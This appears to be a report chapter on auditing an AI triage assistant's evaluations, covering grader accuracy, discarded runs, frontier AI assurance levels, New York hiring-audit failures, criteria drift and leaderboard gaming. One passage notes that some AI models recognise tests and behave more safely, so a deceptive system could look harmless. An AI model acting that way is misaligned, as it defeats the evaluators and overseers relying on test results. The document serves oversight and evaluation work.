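Progress on NIST's testing document has been slow. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed it as an outline, although it had published a full draft of a companion document on how to describe models and datasets. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the project's leader, describes the team as still working on concrete text. When NIST finishes, it will submit the draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. If the international body takes it up, the draft will go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor.

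In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of a separate guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments. Such guidance may help the clinic organise its work, but the panel will still have to decide whether 92% is enough.

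Provisional approval is a better reply to the objection than waiting for a mature standard. The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would update its standards regularly, for example every twelve months, or sooner if experts raised an alert. Similarly, the clinic's approval could lapse after a year unless the panel renewed it, with an earlier review if there were a new model, a change in medical guidance or a cluster of complaints. Agreeing only to review the criteria "as needed" would be a bad answer because the supplier would decide when a review was needed.

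The panel could also let the evaluator try a new criterion alongside the approved ones for six months and publish the scores without counting them towards the pass mark. If the new criterion catches dangerous answers that the approved ones miss, the panel can adopt it at the next review.

An expiry date won't help if members renew the list every year without reading it, and frequent changes make it harder to compare one year's scores with the next. But if members refused to approve any criteria until the science matured, the assistant would still answer 50,000 messages a week, and the supplier would decide which answers were acceptable using its own list.

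## Auditing the evaluation procedure

A good list of criteria is useless if the supplier grades against a different one. The clinic's panel can't read 50,000 answers a week to check for this, so it needs an auditor to examine how the evaluator produced the score. The auditor also reads some answers, but only enough to judge how far to trust the grading.

### What an auditor checks

| Check | What could go wrong at the clinic | Where the auditor looks |
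|---|---|---|
| Criteria | An engineer shortened the approved wording, and "how quickly" dropped out | The exact instructions the grader received |
| Sampling | The evaluator left out messages sent at night | The full list of the week's messages and the rule for drawing from it |
| Versions and logs | The evaluator tested a newer assistant than the one patients use | Version numbers and settings in the test logs and the live service |
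| The grader's accuracy | The grader accepts "seek help if it gets worse" | Clinicians' own verdicts on the same answers |
| Failed or discarded runs | The supplier ran the test ten times and kept the best result | A numbered record of every run anyone started |
| The report | The summary gives 96% overall and omits the 70% for urgent symptoms | The raw results |

Changes in wording are easy to miss because the grader receives the criteria inside a longer set of instructions. El Filali and Bedar point out that the format of the instructions, the model's settings and the surrounding software are part of what an evaluation measures. The auditor therefore needs the text that the grader received, not a copy of the approved list.

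Discarded runs can do a lot of damage. Suppose an assistant that isn't safe enough has a 5% chance of passing any one run by luck. If the supplier runs the test ten times with fresh cases and reports only the best run, the chance of a pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research, deals with this by keeping every started attempt on record, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures. Researchers must also register their planned comparison before they open any of the private results. The clinic could copy both rules by making the supplier notify the auditor before each run. The evaluator may exclude runs that crash for innocent reasons, but the auditor should see those reasons and check whether runs that were going badly crashed more often.

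*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, similarly asks evaluators to commit in advance to what they will report, and later to document failures and differences between runs.

### Reviewing documents and repeating part of the evaluation

Document review is the cheapest technique. The auditor picks a number in the report and traces it back to its source. For the clinic's 96%, that means finding the file of 1,000 verdicts, then the log of the run that created the file, then the script that drew the cases. *ReproBridge* (2026) used the same method in an experiment in which AI models tried to reproduce results from 36 machine-learning papers. An auditor, usually OpenAI's coding agent Codex, traced each reported value to the output, run record and script behind it, looking for copied measurements, altered outputs and substituted calculations.

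If an AI agent does some of the auditing, someone has to be able to check its work too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording which parts an agent generated, what the human auditor accepted or changed, and which versions of the auditing agent and the tested system produced the result.

The auditor also needs a way to record that evidence is missing. An auditor who can choose only between pass and fail will be tempted to pass any claim whose records the supplier has lost. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what an AI companion tells users about itself, labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved".

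Complete records can still be wrong, so the auditor should also repeat part of the evaluation. At the clinic, the auditor could pick 200 of the saved answers at random and regrade them with the same grader, then send the assistant the 200 messages that prompted them and grade the new answers. If the old answers score the same as before but the new ones do much worse, the supplier probably tested a different version or reported a lucky run.

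Repeating an evaluation won't give exactly the same results even if everyone has been honest. In the Japanese medical benchmark, 7.3% of verdicts flipped even though the wording hadn't changed, a rate that would be about 15 verdicts in 200. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should run the clinic's grader several times on the same answers to measure how much its verdicts normally vary. Repeating the evaluation is a good way to catch false reports, but it also repeats any mistake in the criteria or the grader.

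### Planting cases with known answers

A random sample will contain few dangerous answers. If the auditor draws 300 of the week's answers, about 30 will be replies to urgent messages, and perhaps nine of those will lack the necessary advice. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often the grader misses such answers.

The auditor can write 100 answers that two doctors agree are unsafe and mix them with the ordinary answers sent to the grader. If the grader passes 12 of the unsafe answers, it misses about 12% of answers of this kind. The unsafe answers must go only to the grader, since a patient who received one could be harmed.

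Auditors can test their own tools by planting faults for them to find. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) tested its audit software this way, using five kinds of fault across 675 scenarios. The software detected every fault and raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variants. It located the fault 98.19% of the time, just short of the preregistered target of at least 99%.

Planted cases test only for faults that somebody has thought of. They also have to look ordinary, because some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave more safely. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, warns that this could make a deceptive system appear harmless, and argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access to models. The clinic's assistant is less likely to be deceptive, but a planted message in perfect English with a textbook list of symptoms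 would still be a poor test of how it handles real patients. The auditor should base planted cases on real messages and keep the typing errors.

### Regrading a random sample

The clinic would probably learn the most by having clinicians recheck a random sample of the grader's verdicts. The auditor, rather than the supplier, draws 300 verdicts from the full week's log. Clinicians apply the approved criteria to the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a second clinician settles any disagreement. At two minutes an answer, the first reading takes ten hours.

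Suppose they find no errors. If the grader's true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct verdicts would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At 50,000 answers a week, up to 500 verdicts a week could still be wrong. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of verdicts checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 verdicts, which would take about 100 hours.

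Suppose the auditors find six errors in the 300 verdicts they check. The estimated error rate is 6/300 = 2%, or about 1,000 wrong verdicts a week. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or 350 to 2,150 wrong verdicts a week. An auditor who reports "98% accurate" without the interval hides the possibility that the true error rate is twice the estimate.

These figures are averages over all messages. The sample contains only about 30 urgent messages, and even if the auditor finds no errors in those 30 verdicts, the error rate for urgent messages could still be almost 10%. The auditor should therefore draw another 300 verdicts from urgent messages alone.

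The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose the assistant scores 93% on urgent messages, one point above the panel's pass mark, and clinicians find that 2% of the grader's verdicts are wrong. If every error is a bad answer that the grader passed, the assistant should have scored 91% and failed. If the errors are evenly split between false passes and false rejections, they roughly cancel out in the score.

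A supplier may prefer to report how often the grader agrees with clinicians. Suppose each passes 90% of answers and they agree on 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% at random would agree on

0.90² + 0.10² = 82%

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The counts for 1,000 answers make the problem easier to see.

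| | Clinicians pass | Clinicians reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 850 | 50 |
| Grader rejects | 50 | 50 |

The grader passes half of the answers that clinicians reject. The clinic bought the grader mainly to catch those answers, so 90% agreement is a bad result here.

A single kappa can mislead as well. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, an AI model reclassified 70 outputs that the audit software had sorted into five kinds of rule violation. The model and the software agreed on 40 of 42 outputs in the mechanical categories, such as a number outside the permitted range, but on only 2 of 28 in the categories that required interpreting the text. The overall kappa of 0.464 hid this difference by suggesting mediocre agreement throughout. The clinic's auditor should therefore calculate agreement separately for each criterion, as in the pilot.

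### Four levels of assurance

An auditor of one assistant can learn a lot from saved answers and logs. Companies that build the most advanced models have many more systems and more secrets, and they could do much more harm. For these companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be and what the auditor still has to take on trust.

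| Level | Access and time | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Testing found no sign that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas nobody sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
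| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised hardware suppliers |

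The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company's staff say. At AAL-2, the auditor uses company documents to plan the work but bases conclusions on direct evidence, and verifies that the company has deployed the same system that was examined. An AAL-2 audit can therefore catch a company that reports only its favourable evaluations, which an AAL-1 audit probably can't.

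*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by the middle of that year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research, and the paper tentatively dated them to early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. It estimates, with what it calls great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

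The clinic can use some AAL-2 methods for far less money, because repeating part of one evaluation and checking a version number don't require months of work inside the supplier. But it wouldn't learn much about the supplier's other products.

The levels are useful mainly because auditors who use them must state what they haven't ruled out. However, the lists of what each level can detect are based on informed judgement, not measured detection rates. Several authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for such work.

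Companies could try to keep an audit at a low level by withholding documents. The paper recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. In the clinic's case, a supplier that won't hand over its record of runs should lose the benefit of the doubt about how many there were.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

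*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine whole companies because conclusions about one model can be true but misleading. It describes four ways this happens.

An auditor may examine a company's safest system while the company deploys a riskier one elsewhere. For example, the company might let the auditor test the assistant it sells to large hospitals but supply a clinic with a cheaper, riskier one.

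The company may also change the system around the model. Instructions, filters, connected tools and the rules for directing messages to different models all affect behaviour. If the company sends night-time messages to a smaller model, a test at noon won't show how the assistant answers a patient with chest pain at midnight.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. For example, an assistant might give sound advice and its booking tool might work perfectly, but a patient could still be harmed if the assistant books an appointment for next week when it should have sent them to hospital.

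A company with good safeguards on its public product can still have poor security on its internal systems. Someone who steals a model from those systems can run it without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

The paper therefore recommends that lead auditors consider models and their surrounding systems together with governance and computing hardware. Governance includes who can approve a release and what happens when a safety team objects. Hardware matters because a company could use unreported computing power to train or run a model the auditor doesn't know about.

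This is sensible for companies whose unreleased models could be dangerous. For the clinic's supplier, a full hardware inspection would waste money, and the auditor should concentrate on who can change the assistant or the grader without telling anyone.

### What an internal audit function adds

Companies can examine themselves without waiting for outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who work for the company but report directly to its board, which keeps them somewhat independent of the managers they examine. The practice is standard in listed companies and banks, but Gomez and colleagues found that assurance at AI companies mostly concerned narrow technical matters, such as a model's dangerous capabilities.

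Audits can examine a model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous behaviour, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay current longer and need less specialised skills. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current longest, since a company changes its approval rules less often than its models. However, a governance audit on its own could confirm that the right committee approved a model without detecting that the model is dangerous.

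An annual audit would be too infrequent for some of this work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. They suggest auditing different risks at different frequencies, and see advantages in having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. The head of audit can then give staff and outsiders different levels of access to sensitive material.

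The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit function could do this, but the code doesn't require one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says internal auditors aren't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. That seems right, but they can still be useful. An internal auditor at the clinic's supplier could notice discarded runs the same day and stop the practice before anyone wrote a report. But if the board ignored the finding, the clinic might never hear of it. An outside auditor could use the internal auditor's work to decide where to look, and should then independently check a sample of that work.

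### The objection that audits become paperwork

With all these techniques, the evaluator can follow a sound procedure perfectly and still apply a poor criterion, as the case of the Brazilian emergency number illustrates. The supplier may also put its effort into producing good records and treat the auditor's signature as proof of safety.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

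The audits measure how often a tool favours each sex and racial group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or establish whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

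The rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors, or whoever sets their standards, have to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What New York's audits left out

*Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. In late 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent the city's other jobs.

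The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't check that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

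Employers appear to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business had told researchers that many tools on the market fall short of that figure. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding them could be rational, because a published ratio of 0.6 might help someone sue the employer. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole.

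Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 published reports, and 53% of these audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The evidence behind the ratios was often weak. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. An auditor can follow every step of the calculation with such data and learn nothing about the tool. Other reports omitted the tool's version number, so readers couldn't tell whether a change from one year to the next came from the tool or from the data.

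Sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2. The reported 0.8 is therefore compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

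Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others. Even 28% is too high to treat the audits as proof that the tools were unbiased, but some people did. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

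### Who checked the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

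The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. Because so many test calls failed to reach the department, the shortage of complaints was weak evidence of compliance.

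WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. More staff could make the reviews less superficial, but they can't change what an impact ratio measures.

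New York's experience supports part of the objection. The audits gave employers results to publish that readers could easily mistake for evidence that a tool was fair. But many of the failures were procedural. A competent auditor would have rejected random scores, asked about the missing applicants and recorded the version. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies as the department, they found far more problems. New York's experience is therefore a poor reason to abandon procedural audits. The law needed better ones, as well as a way to find out whether the impact ratio was the right thing to measure.

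### Adding a sample of outcomes

The clinic can best answer the objection by combining the procedural audit with a sample of what happens to patients. The clinicians who regrade 300 urgent answers can say whether they would have sent each one and whether the grader applied the criterion correctly. They should make the first judgment before they see the criterion, so that its wording doesn't influence them.

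Suppose they agree that the grader applied the criterion correctly to 294 of the 300 answers, but they would have refused to send 36 of the answers it correctly passed. The procedure is working fairly well, but the criterion is bad. An auditor who checked only the grader would report 98% accuracy and miss this problem. The auditor should send the 36 answers to the panel, which can rewrite the criterion.

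*Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, not just validate the company's choices. This protects against a company choosing easy tests. At the clinic, though, it would be better for the auditor to propose changes and the panel to approve them, since an auditor who wrote the criteria would later have to judge their own work.

The clinic should also follow up with some patients. It could call 100 people a month who had reported urgent symptoms and ask whether they understood the advice, what they did and how long it took them to get care. This would reveal problems that clinicians can't see in the text, such as patients who understood that they should go to hospital but had no way of getting there. *Where the Evidence Lives* gives a similar reason for comparing users' judgements with the system's records. Users can report which claims they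 believed and the records can show what the software did, so both are needed to find cases where users believed the software had done something it hadn't.

Outcomes can't replace the audit of the procedure. If one urgent case in 1,000 ends in a death that better advice would have prevented, the chance that a sample of 100 patients contains no such death is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

With about 5,000 urgent messages a week, that rate would mean around five preventable deaths a week, and the clinic would usually learn of none of them from its monthly calls. In addition to the random sample, the clinic should therefore investigate every serious incident it hears about and have the auditor check whether the grader passed the answer the patient received.

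## Detecting drift from the intended objective

The clinic's grading may be sound when it is audited in January but not by October. Drift, the gradual departure from the objective the panel first approved, is easy to miss because the grading looks much the same from week to week. It can begin in four places.

| What drifts | Example at the clinic | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| How people read the criteria | Clinicians get used to "see a doctor soon" and start to accept it | They give new verdicts on answers they graded a year ago |
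| The grader | The company that makes the grading model updates it | The grader's verdicts on saved answers change, but the clinicians' don't |
| The assistant, as its developer optimises for the test | The assistant sends almost everyone to hospital | The score rises, but patients are no better off |
| The overseer's purpose | The panel starts to protect the clinic's budget | The reasons it gives no longer match the purpose it approved |

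Two kinds of drift can offset each other. If the clinicians become stricter while the assistant improves, the score may stay at 93% all year, and the panel will think nothing has changed.

### People revise criteria as they read answers

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after a study in which nine industry practitioners, all with experience building software on language models, built automatic checks for an AI system. For each of 100 tweets, an OpenAI model had to name up to three well-known people, companies or other entities and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each one while they marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then kept the checks that best matched their marks.

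The nine graders discovered their criteria by grading, even though they needed criteria to start. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

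Participants also meant different things by the same words. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted it to drop the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # sign and so matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes.

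"Impossible" is a strong conclusion to draw from nine developers who spent less than an hour on one small task. None of them had to apply a criterion for months or explain it to an injured patient. But the study is a good reason to plan for revisions, even after a careful pilot.

### Judges can also become stricter

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed a much larger group from May 2023 to August 2024, using 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models, then choose the better answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. Each vote in the study compared two models whose versions were fixed.

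For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Returning voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as better models appeared.

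The share rose by 1.30 points a month even on short, easy prompts in English. Harder prompts might still explain some of the overall rise. This can't be checked directly because the records don't include the prompts' text. The records identify voters by network address, so some "returning voters" may be different people on one connection.

At that rate, an unchanged assistant's approval rate could fall from 93% to below the clinic's 92% pass mark in less than a month. Clinicians with a written criterion should drift more slowly than casual visitors who decide for themselves what "bad" means. Still, the clinic shouldn't compare this year's approval rate with last year's as if the judges' standards had stayed the same. Side-by-side comparisons were more stable, so clinicians could compare new answers with saved ones from a year ago. This would show whether the assistant had improved, but not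 whether the old or new answers were safe.

### When revision is learning and when it lowers the bar

Suppose clinicians notice that the assistant tells patients with chest pain to go to hospital but doesn't warn them not to drive there. If the panel adds that warning to the criterion, it has learned something, because its reason for the change concerns patients and would be equally good whatever the assistant's score.

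Now suppose the assistant often leaves out how quickly to go, and clinicians have read so many of these answers that they no longer mind. If the panel then drops "how quickly" from the criterion, it has lowered its standard. The proper-noun rule in the tweet study could be either case. Relaxing it to "most" is sensible if users only need the main names, but not if participants did so merely because the model kept breaking the rule.

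Before accepting a revision, the panel should ask someone who doesn't know the assistant's score whether the reason for it is convincing. The evaluator should also grade the same saved answers under both the old and new wording. If the score on 200 answers rises from 88% to 93%, at least ten answers have changed from fail to pass. The panel can read the changed answers and decide whether it would want patients to receive them.

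A revision can be justified even if someone benefits from it. In September 2026 Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) changed its score for how well AI agents respond to correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new score favours the newest models, which need fewer corrections, but the reason for the change would be valid whichever models benefited.

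Making a criterion stricter can be unfair too, because the supplier built the assistant to meet the approved version. Unless patients are in danger, the panel should announce the change and give the supplier time to respond.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both versions in its study of how AI companies compete for places on Chatbot Arena.

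The law would work like this at the clinic. At first, an assistant that tells patients with urgent symptoms where to go and how quickly is probably good at recognising emergencies, so the score is informative. Then the clinic makes the supplier's contract depend on the score. The supplier makes the assistant send almost everyone to the emergency department, because that is the easiest way to raise the score. The score on urgent messages reaches 99%, and the needless visits don't count against it because the criterion covers only messages that describe a symptom on the emergency list. The supplier hasn't faked anything, but the clinic can no longer tell from the score whether the assistant can distinguish a heart attack from indigestion.

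Developers can also optimise for a test without copying its questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers raise their scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. Some metrics make this easier. El Filali and Bedar give the example of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A developer can raise a model's score by getting it to imitate the reference wording, even if its answers are factually wrong.

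### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see the scores privately and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 such versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories.

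Reporting only the best score helps a company even if all the versions it tested are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap between the identical model's two scores could be due to chance. The same noise lets a company raise its reported score by testing many versions and reporting the best one. If a company tested 27 equally good versions and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

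The paper is less reliable on the size of the effect in practice. One passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

Private testing also gives companies more of the public's prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received about 30%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

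"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena's operator had, without notice, almost stopped including 205 of 243 models in comparisons, although it listed only 47 as retired. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The paper discloses this, and much of its evidence comes from public records.

### The operator's reply and later changes

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test several versions if capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said the simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of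 500 questions graded by an AI model, so gains there needn't carry over to votes by people.

LMArena is probably right that luck matters less as fresh votes come in, but a company that picks the version voters like best will keep getting more votes, whether or not that version is more accurate. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models to satisfy the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if the objective is to please voters, but El Filali and Bedar note that voters may favour long or assertive answers over correct ones.

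Llama 4 illustrates the problem. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the operator complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered a version customised for human preference. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit".

The operator, LMArena, has since changed some rules. In May 2025 it promised to label a new model's score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten versions at once, until 2,000 fresh votes came in (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the voting data behind the ranking.

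By April 2026 Arena's rules were stricter in one way and vaguer in another. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a "preliminary" label to any released model that Arena first tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it. If a model gets a score before its public release, the provider must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The text now mentions releasing only "a fraction of the data". Providers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score and limit each provider to, for example, three versions at a time, but Arena has adopted neither rule.

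### Monitoring with an anchor set

The grader can change without anyone at the clinic knowing. Companies sometimes update a model and keep its name, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March. A change can also be deliberate. In October 2026 Arena replaced simple rules for spotting agents' failed computer commands with an AI grader, because the rules had flagged correct commands and missed real errors. It changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models' scores shifted. Arena announced this and promised to recalculate old scores, but the clinic can't expect the company behind its grader to do as much.

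An evaluator can use an anchor set to tell a change in the grading from a change in the assistant. An anchor set is a fixed, secret set of saved answers with verdicts that clinicians have agreed on. The evaluator has the grader mark these answers again at intervals. Because the answers stay the same, the assistant can't be the cause of any change in the grader's verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on 18 frequently judged models. For each one, they estimated how much harsher voters had become towards other unchanged models and subtracted that from the verdicts on the model itself. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

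Suppose the clinic's anchor set has 400 answers and the grader initially agrees with the clinicians on 92% of them, or 368. (The panel's pass mark for the assistant is also 92%, but that's a coincidence.) The standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 1.36 points

The clinic sets an alarm at three standard errors below the baseline:

92 − 3 × 1.36 ≈ 87.9%

If nothing has changed, a reading below this should occur only about once in 500 checks. A reading of 86%, or 344 answers, triggers the alarm.

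The formula treats the 400 answers as a fresh sample each time, but they are the same answers, so the noise comes from the grader's inconsistency. At the Japanese medical benchmark's flip rate of 7.3%, about 29 of the 400 verdicts would flip. If flips were equally likely in both directions, the reading would typically move by √29 / 400 ≈ 1.3 points. The formula is about right for a grader that inconsistent, but a more consistent one needs a tighter alarm threshold. The clinic can measure its grader's consistency by running the anchor set several times in the first week.

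When the alarm sounds, clinicians should regrade the disputed answers without seeing any earlier verdicts. If they reach the same verdicts as they did originally, the grader has changed, and the clinic shouldn't use the grader's scores until it is fixed. If the clinicians now disagree with the original verdicts too, either they are reading the criterion differently or medical guidance has changed.

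The overall agreement rate can stay the same while a dangerous kind of error becomes more common. Suppose the 32 disagreements at the start consist of 16 bad answers that the grader passed and 16 good ones that it rejected. A year later, the grader passes 30 bad answers and rejects two good ones. Agreement is still 92%, but the grader is passing almost twice as many bad answers. The clinic should set a separate alarm for each kind of error.

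The supplier must not see the anchor set, and a promise not to train on it is weak protection. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and agreed only verbally not to train its new model on the test. The evaluator should also mix the anchor answers with ordinary ones so that nobody can treat them differently.

### Catching a slow decline

Suppose agreement falls by one point each quarter, from 92% to 88% over a year. The alarm never goes off, because 88% is still just above the 87.9% threshold.

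A cumulative-sum chart catches the decline by adding up small shortfalls. Each quarter, the evaluator calculates how far the reading is below 92%, subtracts a small allowance for noise and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + (92 − reading) − allowance)

A common choice is to set the allowance at half a standard error, here 0.68 points, and to raise an alarm when the total passes five standard errors, here 6.8 points.

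| Quarter | Reading | Shortfall | Shortfall minus 0.68 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 90% | 2 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
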